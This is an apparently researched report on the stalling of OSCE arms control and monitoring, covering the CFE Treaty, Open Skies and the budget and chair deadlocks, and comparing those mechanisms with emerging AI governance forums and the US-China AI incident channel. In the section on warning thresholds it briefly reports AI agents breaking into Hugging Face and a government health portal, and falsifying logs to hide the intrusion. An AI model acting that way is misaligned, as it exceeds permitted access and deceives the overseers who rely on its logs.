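The mission succeeded most clearly in establishing facts. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over separatist territory and killed all 298 people on board. That evening negotiators agreed with the separatists by video link that monitors could visit the crash site, and the monitors set out the next morning. For weeks they crossed the front line almost daily to document the wreckage and bring in foreign forensic experts, until the fighting reached the site. By then the experts had examined its most important parts and recovered bodies for burial. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murdering the passengers and crew.

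On ordinary days the mission published the number, direction and approximate distance of the explosions it had recorded, along with damage to houses, civilian casualties and every refusal of access. It did not usually say who had fired, though readers could often work that out from a crater's direction and a map. Leaving this out made the reports less useful to anyone who wanted a verdict, but it helped keep the mission acceptable to Russia, whose consent it needed every year. Because the same patrols reported on both sides over eight years, the reports are hard to dismiss as either government's propaganda.

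Extending the mission's mandate also required consensus. In March 2022, as the war spread across the country, Russia refused to extend it, and it expired on the 31st. The daily reports had already stopped when the mission withdrew its international staff, so the neutral count of ceasefire violations ended just as the violence became far worse. On 1 March, shelling in Kharkiv killed Maryna Fenina, a Ukrainian member of the mission, while she was fetching supplies for her family.

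International monitors could leave, but most Ukrainian employees lived where they worked, some of them in Donetsk and Luhansk. The authorities there arrested several in April 2022. That September, a court in Luhansk sentenced Dmytro Shabanov and Maksym Petrov, who had been an interpreter, to thirteen years each for treason. In July 2024, a court in Donetsk sentenced Vadym Golda to fourteen years for espionage. The mission's job had been to collect information on military activity, under a mandate that Russia had voted for and renewed for seven years.

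## Why European arms control and the OSCE stalled after 2007

The Vienna Document required Russia to report its tanks but did not limit how many it could have. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set those limits. NATO's sixteen members and the six remaining Warsaw Pact states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. Parliaments ratified the treaty and it was binding in international law, whereas OSCE commitments were only politically binding. It also covered fewer countries than the OSCE. The neutral states never joined, and it had 30 parties after the Soviet Union broke up.

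The CFE Treaty was much stricter than the Vienna Document, and it broke down first.

### Tank ceilings for two alliances

Each alliance could keep at most 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. An army needs these weapons to seize ground quickly. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 of them. Inspectors could then visit up to 15 per cent of a state's declared sites every year, which came much closer to counting tanks barracks by barracks than the Stockholm rules had.

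The CFE Treaty set ceilings for two alliances, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. Its members had already divided the eastern quota among themselves, and when the Soviet successor states split the Soviet share, Russia's limit became 6,400 tanks. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia had joined by 2004, but their tanks still counted against the eastern ceiling. Those six states were entitled to 6,850 tanks in addition to NATO's original 20,000, so the enlarged alliance could lawfully have held 26,850, about four times Russia's limit.

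No NATO government wanted as many weapons as the treaty allowed. Western armies were shrinking, most held far fewer weapons than their limits, and the last American tanks left Germany in 2013. Still, Russian officials had a fair point that the treaty's limits no longer reflected the balance they were meant to establish. They also disliked the separate limits on forces near Russia's northern and southern edges, which restricted its deployments for the war in Chechnya. The parties loosened those limits in 1996.

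### The promises made in Istanbul

At an OSCE summit in Istanbul on 19 November 1999, the 30 parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced limits on the two blocs with limits on each state. Each would have a national ceiling for its own forces and a territorial ceiling for all forces on its land, so American tanks in Poland would count towards Poland's territorial ceiling. A state could exceed its territorial ceiling temporarily, ordinarily by up to 153 tanks. Foreign troops could stay only with the host's consent.

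At the 1999 Istanbul summit, where the adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty was signed, Russia still had troops in Moldova and Georgia, and both countries wanted them gone. Russia promised to leave Moldova by the end of 2002, to close two of its four bases in Georgia by July 2001, and to negotiate over the other two. NATO governments then refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had kept these promises. This reversed the order of 1975, when the East got the commitment on borders it wanted as soon as the Helsinki Final Act was signed, while the West had to wait for the East to ease its visa rules.

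Russia kept much of the bargain. It removed its tanks and other treaty-limited weapons from Moldova by the end of 2001, and in November 2007 it handed over the last of the three bases on territory that Georgia controlled. But its troops stayed in the separatist regions. More than a thousand remained in Transnistria, on Moldova's eastern edge, where they guarded some 20,000 tonnes of old ammunition. Russia said it had closed its fourth Georgian base, in Abkhazia, but Georgia disputed this, and Russian peacekeepers remained there.

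Moscow denied that the promises had any legal connection with the treaty. It ratified the adapted version in 2004, as did Belarus and Kazakhstan, but no NATO state followed. NATO's refusal also strengthened Russia's complaint. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO in 2004 without belonging to the old treaty, and they could join only the new one. NATO territory within a few hours' drive of St Petersburg therefore had no ceiling, although the alliance kept little there beyond four fighter aircraft patrolling Baltic airspace.

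NATO's position rested on a principle worth defending, since such treaties exist to prevent armies from staying in a country without permission. But withholding ratification failed as a tactic. It gave Russia little reason to finish withdrawing and put at risk the inspections and data NATO was already receiving.

### Suspension, 2007

Vladimir Putin announced in April 2007 that Russia would stop applying the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. He signed a decree suspending it in July, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. Russia then stopped sending data and admitting inspectors under the treaty. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on 150 days' notice but had no provision for suspending it. Western governments therefore considered the step unlawful, but they had no means of reversing it.

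Eight months later Russia fought a war with Georgia and recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, another breakaway region, as states. After that it could claim that its troops had the consent of their hosts, meaning the Abkhaz and South Ossetian authorities.

NATO governments kept sending Russia their data for four years in the hope that it would return to the treaty, and stopped in November 2011. Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in March 2015 and withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023. The NATO parties announced the same day that they would suspend the treaty, which still formally exists.

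### Open Skies and an unrevised Vienna Document

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members photograph each other's entire territory from unarmed aircraft. The visiting state gave 72 hours' notice, officers of the host country joined the flight, and any of the 34 members could obtain copies of the pictures. The 30-centimetre resolution was enough to tell a tank from a truck. American satellites took sharper pictures, so the flights mattered most to governments without satellites of their own.

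Disputes over flight restrictions weakened the Open Skies Treaty. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also barred flights within ten kilometres of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it regarded as independent states, because the treaty forbids flights that close to the border of a non-member. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights, including over Hawaii.

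In May 2020 President Donald Trump's administration announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations, and it left that November. European allies regretted the decision because it put their own flights over Russia at risk. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share images from their flights with Washington. It did not get the guarantee it wanted and left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. The other members still fly over one another's territory.

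Governments had also promised to reissue the Vienna Document at least every five years, so the 2011 edition was due for replacement by 2016. Western states proposed lower thresholds and more inspections, which would have closed some of the gaps exposed by Russia's exercises. Russia refused to negotiate, saying that it would not discuss more openness with an alliance that had made containing Russia its policy. It gave the same response to another Western proposal in 2019, and the 2011 text is still in force.

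### Five years of monthly budgets

Meanwhile the member states of the OSCE, which oversees these commitments, could not agree on its budget. After a regular budget of 138.2 million euros for 2021, the 57 states failed to settle on another for five years, and the organisation ran on "provisional twelfths", monthly instalments of the 2021 figure. Natika Kantaria (2026), in *Consensus or Collapse?*, a Stimson Center brief, blames a procedure that lets one state block the whole budget. According to *В ОБСЄ вперше за п'ять років погодили річний бюджет* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Russia had repeatedly vetoed the financial decisions since 2021 and, by the count of Ukraine's mission in Vienna, owed the organisation almost 22 million euros at the end of 2025.

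A frozen budget loses purchasing power as prices rise, even if no one votes to cut it. With inflation of, say, 4 per cent a year, 138.2 million euros buys after five years what about 114 million bought at the start.

The United States then demanded an outright cut as well. At the ministerial meeting in Vienna in December 2025, which Finland chaired, the State Department official Brendan Hanrahan said his government expected the annual budget to fall by at least fifteen million euros by December 2026. He told the ministers that the OSCE was "a forum created to prevent wars; it is not an international ombudsman". *Plenary Statement* (U.S. Mission to the OSCE, 2025), the text of his speech, also asks for a minimum contribution from every state, an end to work on "ideological projects" such as phasing out fossil fuels, and an end to "sidelining the very actors whose presence is essential for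 peace", meaning Russia. Otherwise Washington would keep its membership under review.

In *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE's mounting challenges and struggle for relevance*, the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2025) noted that for the first time since 2022 the United States did not join the states condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Ministerial Council's meeting in Vienna ended with no budget and no chair for 2027. Ministers agreed to close the Minsk Process, the OSCE's framework since 1992 for the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan, after the two countries made peace in Washington.

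Arie Bloed (2025), in *Reform of the OSCE*, compares Hanrahan's speech with one that Putin gave in Munich in February 2007, the year Russia suspended the CFE Treaty. Putin complained that others were turning the OSCE into a "vulgar instrument" of one group's foreign policy and said it should not dictate how states live. The two speeches closely resemble each other, but Bloed points out that Russia, unlike the United States, was not threatening to leave.

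On 19 March 2026, with the Swiss foreign minister Ignazio Cassis as chair, the OSCE states agreed on a budget of 123.1 million euros for the year, 10.9 per cent below 2021, which gave Washington the cut it wanted. More than 100 of about 2,000 staff would have to go, according to The Straits Times' *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years*. In October the British delegation asked for the 2027 budget to rise with inflation, according to the FCDO's *Presentation of the 2027 Unified Budget Proposal*. The Russian ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said that Russia and the United States both opposed any increase, according to Sputnik's *Russia, US Oppose Increasing OSCE's Budget* (2026).

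The OSCE's participating states adopted its 2027 budget on 27 November (OSCE 2026). The budget of 123.2 million euros is a rise of 0.1 per cent and required a temporary pay freeze. In TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026), Polyansky said that Russia joined the consensus because the drafters had taken account of its comments, and that spending on the "humanitarian institutions", which Russia distrusts, would stay at the 2026 level.

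### Six candidates and no chair

A different country's foreign minister chairs the OSCE each year. The chair calls the meetings, drafts the compromises and speaks for the organisation, and normally works with the previous and next chairs. Governments used to choose the chair years ahead, but after 2022 they began to run late. Russia blocked Estonia for 2024, and Malta stepped in only weeks before the year began. At the end of December 2024, the states agreed that Switzerland would chair in 2026.

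Cyprus applied in December 2024 to chair the OSCE in 2027, with the support of the European Union, but Türkiye, which does not recognise the Cypriot government, objected. Georgia applied in January 2026 and campaigned in earnest from September, when the Cypriot bid looked stuck. The Baltic states opposed Georgia's bid most firmly, because of its policy towards Russia and its worsening relations with the European Union, while Slovakia openly backed it, according to Báo Mới's *Nguy cơ OSCE bế tắc trong lựa chọn chủ tịch* (2026), a Vietnamese account of an interview with Polyansky.

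In mid-November Cassis called a special session in Vienna and proposed filling the chair for three years at once, 2027 to 2029. Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan and Norway volunteered, which made six candidates. The idea resembles the linkage of 1975, since a government that dislikes next year's chair might accept it in exchange for the one after. But each added candidate also brings new objections. cash.ch's *Die Schweiz eröffnet die OSZE-Ministerkonferenz* reported that Russia does not in principle want a NATO member in the chair, which counts against Norway. Azerbaijan's human rights record troubles Western governments and campaigners. Apsny.ge's *Rapporteur*, a summary of an article from Brussels, points out that the European Union would also find it awkward to accept Azerbaijan after telling Georgia that its democracy was not good enough.

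Fewer than twenty foreign ministers attended the OSCE meeting in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026, according to the German agency report *Weniger als 20 Außenminister beim OSZE-Treffen in Lugano*. Finland had counted about forty states represented at ministerial level in Vienna a year earlier. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, both stayed away. The same agency report cited a claim by Swiss radio that Washington had spent months unsuccessfully pressing the OSCE to withdraw its observers' report on the 2020 American election, which had criticised Trump's unfounded allegations of fraud.

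Cassis opened the meeting by urging the delegations to agree on a chair before they left. That evening he told reporters that the question was still open and that talks would continue in Vienna the following week, according to Blick's *Ignazio Cassis alerte sur le blocage de la présidence de l'OSCE*. He was still fairly optimistic, but said it was possible to let the organisation die, for example by not naming a chair. The Swiss term ends on 31 December. Polyansky expected the secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, to run the organisation temporarily if nobody had taken over by then, though even this would need further decisions by the states.

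### Russian revisionism

Most European governments attribute the breakdown to Russia's aims. In Vienna in 2025 the Finnish foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, said that Russia was violating every one of the Helsinki principles in Ukraine, and her Polish counterpart, Radosław Sikorski, called today's Russia more aggressive than the Soviet Union of the 1970s. On this view, Moscow wants control over its former Soviet neighbours and drops any agreement that limits or exposes its forces near them. Brezhnev went to Helsinki to get Europe's borders accepted, but Putin has moved some of them by force.

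Russia's actions are consistent with those of a government that cared more about its freedom to use force than about knowing what NATO's armies were doing. It kept troops in Georgia and Moldova against their governments' wishes, and suspended the CFE Treaty shortly before it fought Georgia. It refused to explain its build-up around Ukraine and closed the monitoring mission there once the full invasion had begun. Russia could have done all this without having planned it in 2007.

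It does less well with Russia's conduct before 2007. A state that already meant to throw off the rules had no obvious reason to ratify the adapted treaty, or to hand over bases in Georgia in the very months when it was suspending the old one. Nor can Russian ambitions account for Türkiye's objection to Cyprus, or for the United States leaving Open Skies before Russia did. (American officials would answer that Russian violations drove them out. Their European allies saw the same violations and stayed.)

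### Moscow's account

Russian officials say that the West broke the bargain first. Alexander Grushko, the deputy foreign minister who led the Russian delegation to the ministerial meetings in Vienna and Lugano, said in Vienna that NATO's expansion and its bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 had struck at "the principle of indivisible security". He added that European arms control had fallen victim to "Western aggressive policies". In Lugano he accused NATO and EU countries of using the OSCE as part of a hybrid war against Russia, according to ПРАЙМ's *Грушко* (2026), a Russian agency report. Swissinfo's *Switzerland and Russia clash on value of OSCE* reported that Lavrov had warned in February that the organisation risked "self-destruction".

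Indivisible security sounds much like common security, and it is based on the charter that the OSCE states adopted at Istanbul in 1999. In it, they promise not to strengthen their own security at the expense of other states. The same paragraph gives every state the right to choose its alliances. Russia cites the promise and NATO's new members cite the right, and the charter does not settle which takes precedence.

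This account explains 2007 better than Western governments tended to admit at the time. The old ceilings had become absurd, the new ones were awaiting ratification by NATO parliaments, and the Baltic states had no ceilings. The account also fits some of what happened inside the OSCE. Russia has complained for years that the organisation looks mainly at problems "east of Vienna", and Bloed, who is critical of Russian policy, reports that EU delegations had instructions not to talk to their Russian and Belarusian counterparts. He thinks this undermined the OSCE's purpose as a forum.

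The account explains Russia's choice of victims much less well. Moldova's constitution declares the country neutral, yet Russian troops remain there. Ukraine's 2010 law on non-alignment was still in force when Russia seized Crimea. Russia's rejection of lower thresholds in the Vienna Document is also hard to reconcile with its stated fear of NATO's exercises, since lower thresholds would have given it more information about them. Russian planners may have worried that their own army would have more to disclose, but that would mean secrecy mattered more to them than the threat they described.

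### A rule that protects the default

A third group, which includes Kantaria, focuses on how the institutions work and puts less blame on either side. Others in effect take this view when they argue that the OSCE cannot punish a state that breaks its word or act without that state's agreement, and that the military balance that once made both alliances want limits disappeared in 1991.

The veto matters most through what happens when nobody agrees, and this differs from one decision to another.

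| Decision | Without consensus | Who is content with that |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Monthly instalments of the last agreed figure | States that want no increase |
| Field mission | The mandate expires | States that want no mission |
| Vienna Document | The 2011 text stays in force | States that want no extra openness |
| Chair | The post falls vacant | Hardly anyone |

Russia could end the Ukraine mission or keep the old thresholds by doing nothing. The 2027 budget was also almost exactly at the default, 0.1 per cent above the year before, because the British had to persuade Russia and the United States to pay more, while those two could wait. For the 2026 budget, however, the United States got its cut by threatening to leave and take its contribution with it. A veto would not have helped, because it would have left the budget at its 2021 level in cash.

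The consensus rule explains the vacant chairmanship better than anything else does. Türkiye's dispute with Cyprus is unrelated to the war, yet it can block agreement in Vienna just as the war can. But the rule doesn't explain when the stall began. Under the same rule, the states agreed on the Final Act and the 1986 inspections in a far more dangerous Europe, and they passed budgets until 2021. The CFE Treaty needed no yearly vote to keep working. It failed because parties abandoned it, which they could have done under almost any procedure.

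The explanation based on the lost military balance has a similar problem. It accounts for NATO's lack of hurry, since an alliance that no longer feared a Russian tank attack could leave the adapted CFE Treaty unratified for years. But one would expect the weaker side to keep a treaty that limited the stronger, and it was Russia, the weaker side, that suspended the original CFE Treaty in 2007.

Russia and NATO seem to share the blame for the quarrel over the CFE Treaty, since Russia would not finish withdrawing its forces and NATO members would not ratify the adapted treaty until it did. The wars of 2014 and 2022, for which responsibility was not shared, did far more damage than the loss of the treaty. They also turned the OSCE's consensus rule from a nuisance into a cause of paralysis, because after 2022 many governments no longer wanted to be seen agreeing with Russia about anything.

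Most proposals to get round the veto have been modest. Kantaria advises against suspending states, because the OSCE's value is as a place to talk, and would instead build up voluntary contributions, which need no consensus. The organisation's projects in Ukraine already run on such contributions, about ten million euros a year from individual governments. The drawback is that donors tend to fund the work they prefer.

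An older procedure, the Moscow mechanism, dates from the 1991 human rights conference in Moscow and allows ten states acting together to send experts to examine another state's human rights record without its consent. In January 2026, 23 states used it on Georgia, and the expert's report in February described pressure on the opposition and the press, according to Apsny.ge's *Грузия и еще пять стран претендуют на председательство в ОБСЕ*. Georgia rejected the findings, kept its candidacy for the OSCE chair, and told the ministers in Lugano that double standards were threatening the organisation's survival.

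## Where rival states already discuss AI

China does not belong to the OSCE, so even full agreement among the organisation's members could not settle much about AI. A United Nations scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution briefing).

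The OSCE still does some work on AI. Its Parliamentary Assembly, where legislators from the participating States meet, appointed the Italian MP Federica Onori as special representative on AI in September 2025, a few months before Switzerland took the chair. Her job is to coordinate discussion between parliaments, follow the technology, including its security risks, and propose guidelines. At a conference in Rome she called for "smart and effective" rules and talked mostly about workers and young people, according to Decode39's *OSCE pushes for balanced AI governance*. Legislators cannot commit their governments, and her post is separate from the military measures in the Vienna Document.

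### The UN dialogue and its scientists

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that created two bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners for two days a year, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report for it. The dialogue is open to all 193 UN members, but it cannot draft a treaty because its format is "non-negotiating". Camelli and de Mooij (2026) add in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN gave the dialogue no new money from the regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions.

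The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised economic growth and the adoption of AI. Before the session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building (help for countries that lack the computers and skills to use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

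Camelli and de Mooij had warned in January that the session must not become two days of scripted national statements. Experts who discussed it at a private meeting later in July disagreed about how well it had avoided this. Several thought it gave poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has so far not provided for any later sessions.

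The panel has 40 members and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. They declined to recommend policies in the first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. An agreed set of facts would help governments that distrust each other's claims. But in July the experts also complained that outsiders see little of how AI companies manage risks, beyond what the companies publish. Under the Vienna Document, by contrast, states can check each other's figures.

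### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration there on the risks of the most capable AI models. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

The summits have no secretariat, fixed membership or agreed agenda. Each host chooses the theme, which has shifted from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in France and the AI Impact Summit in India. China endorsed the final statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain declined to. The most useful results came from outside the declarations. In Seoul sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and the Bletchley meeting led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which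 Bengio also chairs. The experts at the July meeting thought this report and the UN panel's had helped different forums converge on a common list of risks.

When each summit starts afresh, participants cannot easily ask a government whether it kept its last promise. Participants at the 1977 Belgrade meeting did ask governments this about their Helsinki commitments, though they achieved very little else.

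### China's proposed organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi Jinping took up the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. A year after the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the organisation, which will probably have its headquarters there. Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to co-operate on innovation, and present China as a partner that will help others build their own AI.

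No Western state has signed. The experts at the July meeting noted that few African states had, and described the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments. They made a similar complaint about Pax Silica, an American initiative with 24 signatories that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Several could not see what it offered, since it had no public framework. Some feared that the two projects together would divide the discussion of AI governance into blocs. Europe was already divided into blocs in 1972, but it had a proposal for a meeting that both would attend, which neither of these initiatives provides.

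### Talks led by trade negotiators

The two main rivals, the United States and China, have recently begun to discuss AI directly. In September 2026 teams led by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed it during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

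Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and should keep the technology under human control, according to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The White House announced the results late the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists two on AI: a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The long list of results also covered Iran, North Korea and tolls on international waterways, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

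On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next talks to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the talks were meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Taiwanese news site United Daily News then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. It is unclear whether the round took place. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November doesn't seem to have been a round of the dialogue, since Xinhua's account mentions no such session.

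American analysts had modest hopes for the November talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the realistic aim was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which made any co-operation harder. He still saw some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure.

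The talks depend heavily on the two presidents. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because the same officials handle trade and AI, a breakdown over tariffs could easily stop the AI talks too.

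### The Shenzhen understanding

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He summarised the agreement as "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

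VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting contains this. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, but he does not mention armed forces. Trump told NBC on the 19th that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). The next day he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

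This was still a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. It also went further than the November 2024 agreement, in which President Joe Biden and Xi accepted that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that nobody has explained what counts as involvement. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation in advance, or that a commander must confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI in order to decide faster than its opponents. Without defined limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

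Such a promise would be hard to verify even if the governments defined it well. Satellites can photograph a tank division but cannot show whether an officer thought about a recommendation before approving it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

The lack of a text also makes it harder to hold either government to the Shenzhen understanding. Charter 77 and the Moscow Helsinki Group could quote what their governments had signed, but a Chinese officer or an American senator could cite only a television interview with a finance minister. On the same day, the leaders did put their names to a statement on nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes a declaration by China, Russia and the United States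 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three governments also agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Trump and Xi could presumably have issued a sentence on AI too if they had agreed on one.

### The five features of the CSCE

The table compares the forums with the CSCE as it stood after the Stockholm Document.

| Forum | All main rivals inside | Regular review | Several subjects traded together | Leaders' signatures | Measures others can check |
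|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSCE, by 1986 | Yes | Follow-up meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna | Yes, through the baskets | Yes, on the Final Act | Yes, with on-site inspection |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Yes, and nobody else | Repeated rounds, but no review of promises | AI and trade discussed side by side, with no open exchange between them | None on AI | None announced |
| UN Global Dialogue and panel | Yes | One more session, in May 2027 | No, as it cannot negotiate | No | No, the panel reports on the science |
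| AI summits | Yes at Bletchley Park; the US stood aside from the Paris statement | No | No | Governments endorse declarations | Company promises, which outsiders can check only in part |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No, the US is outside | Not yet | Unclear | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | None announced |
| OSCE, on AI | No, China is outside | Through the Parliamentary Assembly | No | No | No |

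None of the AI forums covers the announcement of large training runs.

The most surprising gap is in the column on trading subjects together, because Washington and Beijing have plenty to exchange. Washington wants farm purchases and fewer dangerous AI incidents. Beijing objects to the limits on advanced chips. The US Commerce Department tightened these limits on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, by restricting remote access to chips in overseas data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries protested. Yet Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", which suggests that Washington does not mean to offer chips in return for safeguards.

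Chips may also give the United States less bargaining power than they once did. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because Chinese firms are trying to build their own. He thought those firms were probably many years behind. If he is right, China still has reason to want better American chips than it is allowed to buy.

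### What would set off a warning

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, and the press has compared it to the Cold War hotline. Unlike a hotline, which only has to connect two leaders who already know there is a crisis, this channel has to carry news to one government about something that may have happened inside a company in the other country.

Bessent has said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Analysts disagree about which incidents are serious enough to warrant a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or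 economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network and left without damaging anything, the incident would meet Triolo's threshold for warning Beijing but probably not Chan's.

Governments can also only warn each other about incidents they know of. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules that require the major companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. California has a reporting law for certain AI risks and has worked with New York on a common definition of an incident. A federal executive order of June 2026 lets companies give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, but does not require it. With models that anyone can download, it is also not obvious which country should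 warn the other, for example if an American criminal uses a Chinese model for an attack.

The governments have not said who would staff the channel. Triolo suggests technical staff in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. In September the US Treasury was handling the talks. It has expertise in sanctions and tariffs but is unlikely to have someone who could explain, at any hour, what an AI agent was doing.

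Public statements also don't specify what happens after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Vienna Document's 48-hour deadline at least let other governments see that Russia had not explained its build-up around Ukraine. Without a threshold or a deadline, neither Washington nor Beijing can tell whether the other's silence breaks a promise.

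A warning would also need to be believable. Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, and the channel is mainly useful for the accidents. But a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message and call the attack an accident. To persuade the other side, the sender would have to supply evidence such as the agent's activity logs. These might reveal how the model works or what it can do, and Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect such information. The logs may also be wrong. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July, they tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

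Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel between only the United States and China would not have required either government to tell Australia about the breach.

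## Applying notification, calendars and inspection to large training runs

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is for warnings after an AI system has gone wrong, whereas the Stockholm rules required governments to announce large military exercises six weeks before they began. No government gives a rival that kind of notice about a training run. The European Union requires similar notice from companies, the United States did so for a little over a year, and a few published proposals would have states notify each other.

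### Existing rules and draft treaties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies reserve chips and electricity months ahead, so a developer planning a run ten times that size should know before training starts that it will pass the threshold. The rule covers any company that offers its model in the EU, so some American and Chinese developers must notify a foreign authority.

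President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned and current runs above a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, along with the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Since then the federal government seems to have had no general right to know when an American company starts a large run, and without that information it cannot notify Beijing.

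The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a treaty that goes much further. It expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to wipe out humanity if companies build it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning every training run above 10^24 FLOP, and further training above 10^23 FLOP on any model that existed before the treaty. States would report runs above 10^22 FLOP before they start and open the code and data to review. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so the ban would stop work that many companies were already doing.

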